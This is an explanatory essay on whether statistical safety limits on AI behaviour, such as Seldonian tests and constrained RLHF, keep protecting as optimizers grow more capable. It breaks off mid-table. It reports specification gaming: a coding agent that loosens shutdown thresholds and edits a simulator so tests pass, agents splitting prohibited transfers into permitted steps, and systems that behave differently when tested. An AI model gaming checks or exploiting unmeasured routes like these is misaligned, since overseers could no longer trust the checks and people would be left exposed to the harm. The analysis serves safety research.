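# Whether statistical limits on an AI system's behaviour still protect when the system becomes more capable

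## What these constraints are and what it would mean for them to survive

An output-level statistical constraint requires a number computed from a system's observed behaviour to stay within a set limit. It does not otherwise restrict how the system does its job. A hospital might require that a dosing program not increase the share of the day that patients spend with low blood sugar. A university might limit the difference between a grade-predicting model's average error for women and its average error for men. Researchers training a chatbot often use a second model to score its answers for harmful text, and cap the average score.

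The number is a proxy for something like a patient's health, fair treatment, or people not being harmed by what a chatbot tells them. As a system gets better at its job, it also gets better at finding unforeseen ways to do it, and some of these may cause the harm the limit is meant to prevent without changing the number. How far this undermines such limits is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one.

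### The parts of a constraint

Suppose a parcel company uses a planning program to schedule its vans. The program tries out schedules and keeps the ones that deliver the most parcels per shift. It is an *optimizer*, a process that searches for behaviour that scores high on an *objective*, in this case parcels per shift. A training algorithm that adjusts a neural network, a trained agent that makes plans, biological evolution, and a firm are also optimizers. A *policy* is a complete rule for how the system acts in each situation. Here, it determines where each van goes, in what order, and how many minutes it spends at each stop.

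The company wants to avoid injuries to people on the road. Injuries are too rare to guide weekly scheduling, so the company uses a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing it cares about. Trackers in the vans record speed, and the company sets a limit of two minutes on one statistic, the fleet's average speeding time per shift.

Written generally, the optimizer's problem is

maximize J(π) over all π in Π, subject to g(π) ≤ 0

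where π is a policy, Π is the set of policies within the optimizer's reach, J(π) is the expected reward, and g(π) is the statistic minus its limit. For the vans, g(π) is average speeding minutes minus two. The policies in Π that satisfy the constraint are the *feasible policies*. In practice nobody knows g(π) exactly. The company sees some finite number of shifts and computes an estimate from them, usually written ĝ. And injuries appear nowhere in the formula. The belief that less speeding means fewer injuries belongs to the designer, and the optimizer receives only g.

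This is the standard form in constrained reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to maximize reward while keeping a separate cost under a limit. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for problems as different as medical question answering and protein design, where the limit is a risk tolerance that the user sets.

### The Seldonian framework

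Estimates can mislead, because a schedule that looks compliant on the shifts the company happened to record may produce plenty of speeding afterwards. Searching through many policies makes this worse. Prinster and colleagues point out that anyone who picks the most ambitious policy whose estimated risk looks safe will tend to pick one whose risk was underestimated.

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, designed a framework to deal with this problem. They named it after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. A Seldonian algorithm has to satisfy

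Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the training data, a is the learning algorithm, a(D) is the solution the algorithm returns, and δ is the probability of failure the user will accept. Only D is random, so the probability is over which training data happen to be drawn. Any given solution either breaches the limit or does not. If δ is 0.05 and someone runs the algorithm on many fresh data sets, they should expect at most about five runs in a hundred to return a solution that breaches the limit.

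UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial that accompanies the framework, sets out one way of meeting this condition.

1. Split the data into two parts, D₁ for finding a solution and D₂ for testing it.
2. Search D₁ for a *candidate solution*: the one that scores best on the objective among those that look likely to pass the test in step 3. Such predictions run overconfident, because the search overfits D₁, so the tutorial doubles the safety margin at this stage and openly calls that a hack.
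3. Run the *safety test*. Measure the candidate's behaviour on the m cases in D₂ and compute an upper bound on the true value of g: the average of the measurements plus t·s/√m. Here s is their standard deviation and t comes from Student's t-distribution, the usual table for judging averages from limited samples, at confidence 1 − δ.
4. If the bound is zero or less, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

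The option to decline matters because an ordinary learning algorithm always returns a result, however little data it has. When a Seldonian algorithm declines, whatever was in place before stays in place. Thomas and colleagues concede that the framework may not suit applications where declining is unacceptable.

This works because the algorithm returns a bad solution only if the true g is above zero while the computed bound is at or below zero. The true value then lies above its upper bound, which happens with probability at most δ. As the tutorial also concludes, any method of selecting the candidate will do, provided it never used D₂. A better search in step 2 therefore does not weaken the test in step 3, even if the optimizer becomes much more capable.

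The guarantee no longer holds if a developer keeps submitting candidates to the same D₂ until one passes. When Thomas and colleagues tested 27 candidates on a single data set, they had to require a stricter bound for each.

There is also a choice between an exact guarantee and one that needs less data. The t-test assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which is only approximately true, and algorithms that rely on such assumptions are called "quasi-Seldonian" in this framework. A stricter method, Hoeffding's inequality, needs only a known range for the measurements. In a synthetic hiring example, the Hoeffding version needed around 300,000 records before it returned a solution more often than not, while the t-test version needed about 10,000.

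Thomas and colleagues tried the framework on the records of 43,303 Brazilian university students, predicting each student's grade average over the first three semesters from nine entrance exams. They set a limit of 0.05 grade points on the difference between the average prediction errors for men and women, with δ at 0.05. Three standard methods (linear regression, a small neural network and a random forest) overpredicted men's grades and underpredicted women's, with gaps of 0.27 or 0.28 points on a four-point scale. The Seldonian versions had gaps between 0.01 and 0.03, but meeting the limit made their predictions slightly less accurate overall.

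In a second experiment, Thomas and colleagues tuned insulin doses. People with type 1 diabetes use a formula to decide how much to inject before a meal, and two numbers in it need tuning to the person. The experiment tuned them for one simulated adult, using a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. The constraint was that, with 95% confidence, a new setting must not increase the prevalence of low blood sugar, which is more dangerous than high blood sugar. A standard algorithm often increased it when data were scarce, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never increased it in 200 trials. It sometimes found an improvement after one month of data and always found one after about five months.

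Under both algorithms, though, the simulated patient often spent more time with high blood sugar. Low and high blood sugar trade off against each other, and the constraint covered only low blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues call the rise undesirable but fairly point out that they had not told the algorithm to avoid it. A user could add the missing limit, but an algorithm of this kind enforces only the limits it is given.

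### The same design applied to language models

Developers commonly shape a language model's answers with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. When a single score covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, the two goals conflict.

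Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated helpfulness from harmlessness. Their annotators ranked answers independently on each, and marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of fourteen categories. If the prompt is "How to become a serial killer", a thorough reply ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. The researchers used these judgments to train a reward model R and a *cost model* C, a learned function that scores how harmful an answer is, above zero for unsafe and below zero for safe.

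What they wanted was a cost of zero or less for every answer to every prompt. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to enforce that over all possible answers, so they settled for the average:

maximize E[R(y, x)] subject to E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0

where x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, E is the average over both, and d is a setting that tightens or loosens the limit. The training algorithm handles the constraint by putting a price on cost. It maximizes reward minus λ times cost, raising λ when the average cost is over the limit and lowering it when there is room to spare. After three rounds on Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, human evaluators found the answers both more helpful and less harmful than the original model's. Still, the step from every answer to the average answer gives up a lot, since a few terrible answers can hide among many mild ones.

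The formula is still in use. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the "standard constrained RLHF objective", and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) starts from it but moves the trade-off from training to when the model writes its answer.

Safe RLHF aims at the limit without offering any assurance of having met it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, therefore put it inside the Seldonian procedure. Their method, HC-RLHF, keeps the separate reward and cost models and sets aside some prompts for a final test. During training it imposes a deliberately pessimistic version of the constraint:

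(average cost) + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

The threshold τ is the average cost the user will tolerate. K grows when the user demands more confidence or when there are fewer samples. Training reuses the same prompts many times, which makes a candidate look safer than it is, and the extra margin compensates for this. A further term keeps the model near its starting point by penalising KL divergence, an average measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The procedure then runs the safety test on the held-back prompts, with the same t-test bound as before, and returns either the trained model or "No Solution Found".

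Chittepu and colleagues applied this to three small models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B (the last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters). To check the guarantee, they trained the smallest model thirty times with τ at 0 and δ at 0.1, and no run breached the limit. That is encouraging, but a method that failed 9% of the time would still produce thirty clean runs about once in seventeen attempts. The result therefore fits the promised failure rate of at most 10% without showing that the method does much better. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment never tested the option to decline.

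They then compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on the LLaMA model at five thresholds, from 0 down to −12, with one run per threshold. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. They also used GPT-4 to compare the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. HC-RLHF won 46 comparisons on harmlessness and lost 29, with 25 ties. On helpfulness it won 55 and lost 30, with 15 ties. The GPT-4 comparison provides some independent evidence, because the other two tests graded the language model with the same cost model used to train it.

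### What the guarantee covers

The theorem behind HC-RLHF is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the cost model's average score for the language model's answers is no higher than τ. It assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve and that people will ask the same mix of questions after release as in the data.

That sentence is several steps removed from what happens to people because of an answer. Annotators read similar answers and judged how harmful they were, and the cost model imitates those judgments. Its scores are then averaged over all prompts, and that average is estimated from a finite sample. The t-test deals only with the last step, from the sample to the true average, and would be just as valid if the cost model were badly wrong about what is harmful.

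Even the threshold is less meaningful than it looks. Dai and colleagues trained their cost model with extra terms that push answers labelled unsafe above zero and answers labelled safe below it, so zero marked a boundary that people had drawn. Chittepu and colleagues left those terms out and trained on comparisons alone. This loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding ten to every score would leave it unchanged. The comparisons therefore don't fix where zero lies, and an average cost at or below zero does not by itself mean that the typical answer is harmless.

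Some of the same group have since constrained the whole distribution of costs, because an average misses rare severe harms (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*). The costs still come from a cost model.

### Why people use them anyway

One good reason to use these constraints is that anybody can check them, and few other safety claims about machine learning systems are as easy to settle. An auditor with a sample of the system's behaviour can compute the constrained statistic and its margin of error, and a company that disputes the result can repeat the calculation.

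Checking a constraint also doesn't require looking inside the system, which matters because nobody can yet tell from a large network's internals how it will behave. The same test applies to a linear formula, a neural network with billions of parameters, and a dispatch office full of people. The method Prinster and colleagues propose doesn't need access to the training process of the policy it regulates.

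These constraints also let users define bad behaviour in terms they understand. The older way to discourage something is to subtract a penalty from the objective, which forces the user to choose a weight for the penalty. In the student-grade data, a weight of 0.1 left the gap between men and women at 0.26 points and a weight of 1.0 reduced it to 0.04, but a user could not have known this beforehand. A limit of 0.05 grade points is in units that an admissions officer understands. UMass Amherst gives the example of a user who types that the false positive rates for men and women may differ by at most 0.01. In the insulin case, a doctor only needs to recognise a bad day, and the algorithm has to work out which settings lead to one.

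In both of those experiments, the alternative was an unconstrained algorithm that did the harm. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not address undesirable behaviour "that the user never considered".

### Holding and protecting

The question whether a constraint survives a more capable optimizer has two readings, and much confusion comes from running them together.

A constraint can survive in two senses. It *holds* if the measured number stays within its limit, so g(π) ≤ 0 for the policy π that the optimizer ends up with. It *protects* if the harm that the number stands for also stays bounded, so h(π) ≤ H, where h(π) is the expected harm under the policy and H is the most harm the designer would tolerate.

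Suppose the parcel company's program finds that it can deliver more by cutting rest breaks. Speeding stays under two minutes per shift, but tired drivers hit more cyclists. The constraint still holds but no longer protects. Cutting breaks is an *unmeasured route*, a way of causing the same harm without moving the measured number. (The rise in high blood sugar in the insulin experiment was instead a different harm, on which nobody had placed a limit.) A constraint can also be breached without causing harm. For example, drivers who speed on empty roads at four in the morning may hurt nobody.

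The Seldonian guarantee and the HC-RLHF theorem both concern whether a constraint holds, which engineers can often secure and sometimes prove. The cyclists need the constraint to protect them, and that depends on a relation between g and h that no test on g can establish.

### Four ways of becoming more capable

"More capable" is also too coarse a phrase, because different gains change different parts of the problem.

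An optimizer may gain new actions. Suppose the company connects its planning program to the payroll and the repair shop, so the program can now set bonuses and postpone brake inspections. In the notation above, Π still contains all the old policies, but it has grown to include ones the designer did not have in mind when choosing to measure speed.

With more search, the program has the same levers but compares ten million schedules instead of a thousand. It gets closer to the best feasible policy, which may be a strange one that a weaker search would have missed. Whether this is dangerous depends on how that policy increases the number of parcels.

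With a better model of the world, the program can predict a schedule's effects without trying it. It might predict that drivers with a tight window after lunch will skip the break without being told to. The program would then get the extra deliveries without scheduling a missed break. A less informed optimizer could find such a schedule only by chance.

The remaining gain is knowledge of how one is measured. If the trackers sample speed once a minute, or lose their signal under railway bridges, an optimizer that knows this can treat speeding and recorded speeding as separate quantities. The statistic then stops measuring speeding, whereas in the other three cases it still measures what it always did and any extra harm comes about in some other way. This knowledge also threatens the safety test in a way the other gains do not, since a system that can tell when it is being tested may behave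 differently during the test.

New AI models tend to bring all four gains at once, so when a larger model games a limit that a smaller one respected, it is hard to tell which gain was responsible.

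## Why a stronger search can satisfy a constraint and still do the harm

New actions, a longer search and a better model of the world all enlarge the set of policies that an optimizer can find. Write Π_c for that set at capability c, and suppose that a more capable optimizer can still find everything a weaker one could. Suppose too that it always takes the feasible policy with the highest reward, π_c. Then, as c grows:

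- the reward J(π_c) rises or stays the same, because the old choice is still available
- the statistic stays within its limit, g(π_c) ≤ 0, because the optimizer rejects every policy that breaches it
- the harm h(π_c) may rise, fall or stay put, because h appears in neither the objective nor the constraint

The constraint g(π) ≤ 0 guarantees that the harm stays at or below H only if h(π) ≤ H for every policy π that satisfies the constraint and that the optimizer might reach. Some statistics, such as a complete count of the harm, provide this guarantee, but a proxy that has tracked the harm so far may not.

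Suppose the parcel company can make its deliveries in three ways, and the planning program must pick one and stick to it. The company sets a limit of 1 on measured harm.

| | Reward | Actual harm | Measured harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A (speeding) | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Route B (skipped rest breaks) | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Route C (careful driving, full breaks) | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A program that knows only A and C picks C, because A breaches the limit. Without the limit it would have picked A, so the limit has prevented real harm, and anyone who tested it on this program would conclude that it works. A program that also finds B picks B. Actual harm rises from 0 to 5, the same as with no limit. Measured harm stays at 0, so the company sees only that its reward has gone up by half.

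Both B and C satisfy the limit, so reward alone decides between them. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, make the general point that a constraint gives no reason to prefer one permitted option to another. They add that the best solution tends to lie right at the limit. For example, a developer who must include some rent-stabilised flats in a profitable tower will probably include the minimum number. So a capable optimizer is likely to do as much harm as a limit permits, even where it has no way to do harm that goes unmeasured.

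Harm does not always grow with capability, though. Suppose a still better search finds Route D, in which staff sort the parcels before loading, with a reward of 11 and no harm. The program switches to D and the harm disappears. But a limit's good record with a weaker optimizer doesn't guarantee that it will prevent harm with a stronger one, because no test of a program that had never found B could have revealed the problem. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, an error that looks small on tested examples may be much larger on the policies that optimization reaches, unless the error has a known bound on every policy.

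### Nearest unblocked strategy

So far nothing explains why the next option an optimizer finds would be harmful, like B, rather than harmless, like D. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gave a reason in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment.

Yudkowsky imagines an AI system whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin. The programmers notice and subtract 100 points for that, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise every legally scheduled drug, and it starts planning research into a new one. Further patches lead it to consider building a separate machine to administer heroin, then paying people to do it, then running advertisements to persuade people to take it voluntarily. After the last patch it goes back to taking out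 the rubbish, and all seems well. But it keeps improving until the programmers can no longer edit it, and then it finds a way to alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of natural opiates.

Heroin scored well because it produces a lot of what the objective counts. Banning heroin doesn't change what the objective counts, so the next-best plan is likely to work in much the same way and do much the same harm. In the parcel example, B earns nearly as much as A because both get more deliveries out of each driver's shift, which is also why both cause accidents.

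The programmers in this story use penalties instead of limits, but that makes little difference here. Suppose the parcel company subtracts λ times measured harm from the reward. Route A then scores 10 − 5λ, while B stays at 9 and C at 6. If the program has found only A and C, any λ above 0.8 makes it choose C. Once it has also found B, any λ above 0.2 makes it choose B, and no increase in λ will make it choose C.

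*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) contains an even simpler case, where an agent uses a learned model to predict costs. The safe action has a reward and cost of 0, and the unsafe action has a reward and cost of 1. The model's data contained no example of the unsafe event, so the model predicts zero cost for both actions, and the agent takes the unsafe one. Real-world feedback then reveals the cost, and the training algorithm keeps raising the penalty weight on cost. The agent's choice never changes, because the weight multiplies a predicted cost of zero.

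Yudkowsky expects the problem to recur under three conditions:

- **The system searches.** It chooses actions for their consequences, or runs some other search, so that whatever favoured the blocked option can also favour a similar one.
- **The domain is rich.** There are too many neighbouring options for anyone to be sure of having described them all. In noughts and crosses a designer could ban the centre square and check that no other square plays the same role. Nobody can do that for every way of drugging people.
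- **The system lacks a complete definition of what its designers value.** A chess program can have an exact test for checkmate, so its designers don't need to keep patching its idea of a good result.

The parcel program meets all of these conditions: it searches, it works on real roads, and its designers have given it only parcels and minutes of speeding. A program that arranges boxes in a van and has an exact rule against overloading might well not meet the last two.

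Yudkowsky notes that people also do this when a law bans a profitable practice, often switching to something that barely complies. An early software example is Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that devised its own rules of thumb and used them to design fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to reserve a minimum share of its tonnage for fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as the tenders, so that they could replace damaged ships on the front line. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to slow these exchanges, but Lenat reported that the changes created more loopholes than they removed, including one that let a damaged ship sink itself to keep the fleet agile. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that language-model agents on ordinary tasks sometimes split a prohibited transfer into several permitted actions.

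Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, replied in the comments on Yudkowsky's entry. He largely agreed with the argument but drew a different lesson. A system that maximizes something explicit and rules out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed", he wrote, so reasonable people will mostly explore other designs. On this view, a problem that affects only unworkable designs does little to predict what will go wrong in practice. Yudkowsky answered that their real disagreement might be over whether advanced systems will maximize anything over a rich space of possibilities. Christiano had proposed agents that choose the action their overseer would most approve of, and Yudkowsky bet that these too would maximize something once somebody filled in the details.

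Christiano's reply is a weaker defence of statistical constraints than it might seem, because Safe RLHF and the methods built on it do maximize an explicit score within an explicit limit. But a reward model and a cost model trained on thousands of human judgments are much less crude than a happiness score with a list of banned drugs.

Yudkowsky's remedy is to have a system choose only from strategies that people have approved, instead of from everything except a banned list. The parcel program could not skip rest breaks if the company had approved only schedules that included them. But it would also miss Route D until somebody thought to approve it.

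### Limits learned from examples

Another remedy is to have the system infer the purpose of the patches. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrated this with a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. When its owner forbids it to break white vases, it breaks a blue one, and when the owner forbids that too, it breaks a red one. It would be better for the robot to treat the first few patches as examples and infer that it shouldn't break vases at all. Armstrong noted that even the first patch requires some learning, since the robot must recognise a white vase in any place and any light. A varied enough set of patches might lead a system to infer restrictions that nobody had listed, such as not imprisoning small children. Armstrong left open whether this can work, and whether the system might instead learn to manipulate the person giving the patches.

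The cost model in Safe RLHF is a learned patch in roughly this sense, and it should block many of the near neighbours that a fixed list would miss. But a learned limit has errors of its own, and a search for high reward may find them.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, worked out when this happens in a simple case. A language model writes N answers to the same prompt. A learned safety filter discards some, and the system returns whichever remaining answer a reward model scores highest. Raising N makes the search stronger without changing anything else. Suppose that, on any one draw, there is a probability ε of getting an unsafe answer that passes the filter and outscores every safe answer the model could give. The probability that the system returns an unsafe answer is then at least

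1 − (1 − ε)^N

With ε at 1%, the chance that at least one unsafe answer gets past the filter is about 63% for 100 draws and 99% for 500. A better filter delays this failure but doesn't prevent it. If ε were one in a million, the chance would reach 95% after about three million draws. A filter's accuracy on an average answer is therefore a poor guide to safety under heavy search, which depends on whether the highest-reward answers are safe. If they are, drawing more answers can make the system safer.

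Wachi and colleagues found that drawing more answers can make the returned answers more or less safe, depending on the reward model. They drew 256 answers from a seven-billion-parameter model for each of 714 prompts, taken from test sets of harmful requests, and used a separate classifier to judge which of the answers accepted by the filter were unsafe. With a single draw, 9.1% of the returned answers were unsafe. With 256 draws, the figure rose to 13.4% under one reward model and fell to 6.8% under another, although the answers and the filter were the same. The reward model that raised the figure came from Safe RLHF and scores only helpfulness, which may explain the difference. If so, a drawback of separating helpfulness from harmlessness is that the objective no longer penalises unsafe answers that the filter wrongly accepts.

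### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general result about incomplete objectives in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the world has L attributes that a person cares about, and more of each is better. Resources are finite, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes.

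If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute left out of its objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If one of these attributes were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that is in the objective, and score higher. So it would not have finished optimizing.

Their example is a system that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the objective because these are the easiest to measure. As the system optimizes, total value rises, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same thing happens whichever two attributes the objective contains.

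This loss may be tolerable if the attribute's lowest possible value is tolerable, but a further theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. The condition is that for every level of value u, however low, the possible states worth at least u form a bounded region. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. When the condition holds and some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, any incomplete objective eventually leaves the person below u. The condition typically holds because of diminishing returns, where each extra unit of revenue is worth less than the one before, while each lost unit of well-being hurts at least as much as the last. It would fail if value were simply the sum of two attributes and resources capped that same sum, because the robot could then trade one for the other forever and the person would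 lose nothing.

The theorems concern objectives, but it is easy to add limits to the model. In the recommendation example, if no attribute can fall below zero, the best total is 20, with each attribute at 5. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement pushes both to about 7.1 and drives diversity and well-being to zero, for a total of 14.1. If diversity must stay at 5 or more, revenue and engagement settle at about 6.1, diversity is exactly 5 and well-being is still zero, for a total of 17.2. If well-being must also stay at 5 or more, the total returns to 20.

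The limit on diversity helped a lot but did nothing for well-being. The short proof covers this case too, because the system can gain by lowering any attribute that is still above its floor, and an attribute without a floor goes to its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examined the extreme version, in which the robot keeps every attribute its objective doesn't mention exactly where it was. Any gain on a suitably chosen objective is then a gain for the person. They acknowledge that this is hard to do for a large and unknown set of attributes.

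The model applies to a limit meant to prevent a single harm if that harm has several causes. Road injuries, for example, depend on both speed and tiredness. A cap on speeding guarantees a minimum of one kind of care but leaves drivers' rest unspecified. But the model assumes that every attribute competes for the same resources. If well-rested drivers delivered more parcels, the planning program would not increase deliveries by cutting their breaks, and the cap on speeding might be enough. The result therefore applies to a constraint only to the extent that causing the unmeasured harm helps the system meet its objective.

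### How much a designer would have to specify

Perhaps designers could avoid this harm by describing what they want in enough detail. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, tried to calculate how much detail that would take.

In the paper's setting, a designer's true preferences, r*, give every possible outcome a score between −1 and 1. The agent receives only a proxy, r̂, but knows exactly how its environment works. It chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score. Both r* and r̂ score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about, which is what "consequentialist" means in the paper.

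Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two ignorant robots. The first knows nothing about the world or its owner's wishes. It will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. They call the best expected score available to such a policy the contemporary value, V₀. The second is extremely capable but pursues an arbitrary goal, unrelated to what anyone wants, and might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The best expected score from pursuing such a goal is the primordial value, V̄, which they take to be close to zero and far below V₀. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two.

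Their main theorem concerns how much information the proxy must carry if a fully informed agent is to stay above that threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The left side is the number of bits of information that r̂ contains about r*. On the right, D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one landing heads with probability V† and the other with probability V̄ + σ̄/2, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the score that the arbitrary goal produces. D grows as good outcomes become rarer. The number p is the chance that a capable agent aiming for the most easily achieved outcome would succeed, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The right side is divided by p because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, and so has to supply enough good ones for at least one to be achievable.

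A fixed proxy with less information than this leads to catastrophe when the agent is capable enough. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and has to minimise outages while passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so the tests still pass. The designer could patch either trick after noticing it, but, as in Yudkowsky's story, there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

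The size of the bound depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001 and p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least four million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. But D depends on how rare good outcomes are, and a long description doesn't by itself make an outcome rare. If one in a thousand trajectories of the grid were safe, picking out a safe one would take about ten bits, even if writing it down took terabytes.

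The theorem also assumes that the scores of different outcomes are independent, so learning one gives no information about the others. Human preferences don't fit this assumption, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others. A second version of the theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between them. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement could remain enormous, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together, so grouping them need not raise p. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. This seems to be the biggest gap in the argument, since generalisation is what makes reward models useful.

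They also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Suppose the agent starts from the best uninformed policies and is penalized, in proportion to KL divergence, for moving away from them. Then, however few bits the designer can send, some positive amount of optimization for some proxy does better than V₀, as long as some of those starting policies may turn out better than others. Intuitively, even a very noisy signal of what people want is worth following a little way. The proof shows that value rises as optimization increases from zero, but it does not establish where to stop or how much there is to gain. It also guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, which may not be the one the designer has.

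The theorem applies directly to a ban on particular outcomes, because the designer can give those outcomes a very low score in r̂. The ban then helps only by the information it adds. The theorem does not apply as directly to a limit on an average, since no single outcome satisfies or breaches it. A penalty on cost would make the limit part of the score, but the right penalty depends on the environment, and the theorem assumes that the designer fixes the proxy without that knowledge. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, likewise found that a single reward function of the usual step-by-step kind cannot express most tasks with several objectives. These results therefore do not prove that an average-cost limit must fail against a capable optimizer.

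A constraint also has to achieve less than an objective, because it only has to contain one harm. The information bound is about keeping the total value of the outcome above a threshold, and that value depends on everything the designer cares about. Containing one harm sometimes takes very little information. "No van moves between midnight and six" is a short rule, and even a brilliant planner that obeys it will cause no collisions with moving vans during those hours. "No schedule causes an injury" is just as short, but the company can't measure whether a schedule complies without knowing the ways in which schedules injure people, and a better planner may find one that the company doesn't know.

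## Limits on averages and percentiles

Suppose the parcel company had a perfect record of every injury its vans cause and how serious each one was. To set a limit, the company would still have to reduce that record to a single number, usually an average or a percentile. Either choice discards information about how the harm is spread across occasions, and an optimizer may find a way to spread it that does more damage without changing the number.

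### Harm as a budget

Researchers usually study limits on averages with a *constrained Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process describes a task as a series of steps. At each step the system is in some state, its policy π chooses an action, it receives a reward, and it moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost at each step and a limit d on the expected total. In the form that Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, use, the limit is

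J_c(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs at successive steps and γ is a number below 1 that gives later costs less weight. As before, the aim is to maximize expected reward within the limit.

Training algorithms often enforce the limit with a *Lagrange multiplier*, which is the price λ on cost that Safe RLHF uses. After each round of training, the algorithm sets

new λ = max(0, λ + η · (J_c(π) − d))

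where η controls the size of the adjustment. The price lags behind the system's behaviour, and Belouadah and colleagues describe the results: unsafe behaviour while λ is still small, excessive caution once it has grown, and swings between the two. Their algorithm adds a correction that acts only while the cost is over the limit, which brings the system back under it sooner. The permitted policies and the best solutions stay the same, so this helps the constraint hold without reducing the harm that the limit allows.

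When harm is below the limit, the penalty on further harm falls, so the system tends to cause as much harm as it is allowed. In the earlier table of delivery routes, the program had to pick one route and stick to it. Suppose it can now choose again for each shift, and the only options it has found are speeding (reward 10, harm 5) and careful driving (reward 6, harm 0). If average harm must stay at or below 1, its best plan is to speed on one shift in five. Average harm is then 1 and average reward is 6.8, compared with 6 for driving carefully on every shift.

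The same reasoning applies whenever a limit d on average harm rules out the policy the optimizer would otherwise have chosen. If a permitted policy's average harm is below d, the optimizer can raise the average reward by following the forbidden policy on a small share of occasions, and it can increase that share until the average harm reaches d. So, if the optimizer can mix policies in this way, the best permitted policy causes as much harm as the limit allows. A more capable optimizer is better at finding the occasions on which a given amount of harm earns the most reward.

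An average doesn't distinguish between a little danger on every shift and a lot of danger on a few. This may be acceptable if the company chose a limit it would accept however the harm is distributed.

### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

Belouadah and colleagues define costs as zero or more, so an average cost of zero means that no step had a cost above zero. In Safe RLHF, safe answers have costs below zero, so a very safe answer can offset an unsafe one in the average.

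A limit on average harm can let safe answers offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, a model answers two prompts, with harm scores of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which is within a limit of zero, but the second answer is unsafe.

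To test how much this matters, one experiment used sets of prompts chosen so that Alpaca-7B's average cost was above, near or below zero. On the set with the lowest average, the model met the limit before any safety training, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Because the average was already low enough, Safe RLHF put little pressure on the model to improve. In the last steps of training, about a third of the answers in each batch of 128 were still unsafe.

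Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) prevents very safe answers from offsetting unsafe ones by replacing each cost C with max(C, 0) before taking the average. Every safe answer then counts as zero, so the average is zero only if every answer is safe. In each round of training, the algorithm uses the cost model to sort answers into safe and unsafe. It trains on the safe ones for helpfulness alone and on the unsafe ones for a mixture of helpfulness and lower cost. The weight on cost can only rise, up to a ceiling.

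Peng and colleagues compared the two methods on Alpaca-7B and on Llama3.2-3B:

| Model | Average cost | Safe answers according to the cost model | Safe answers according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
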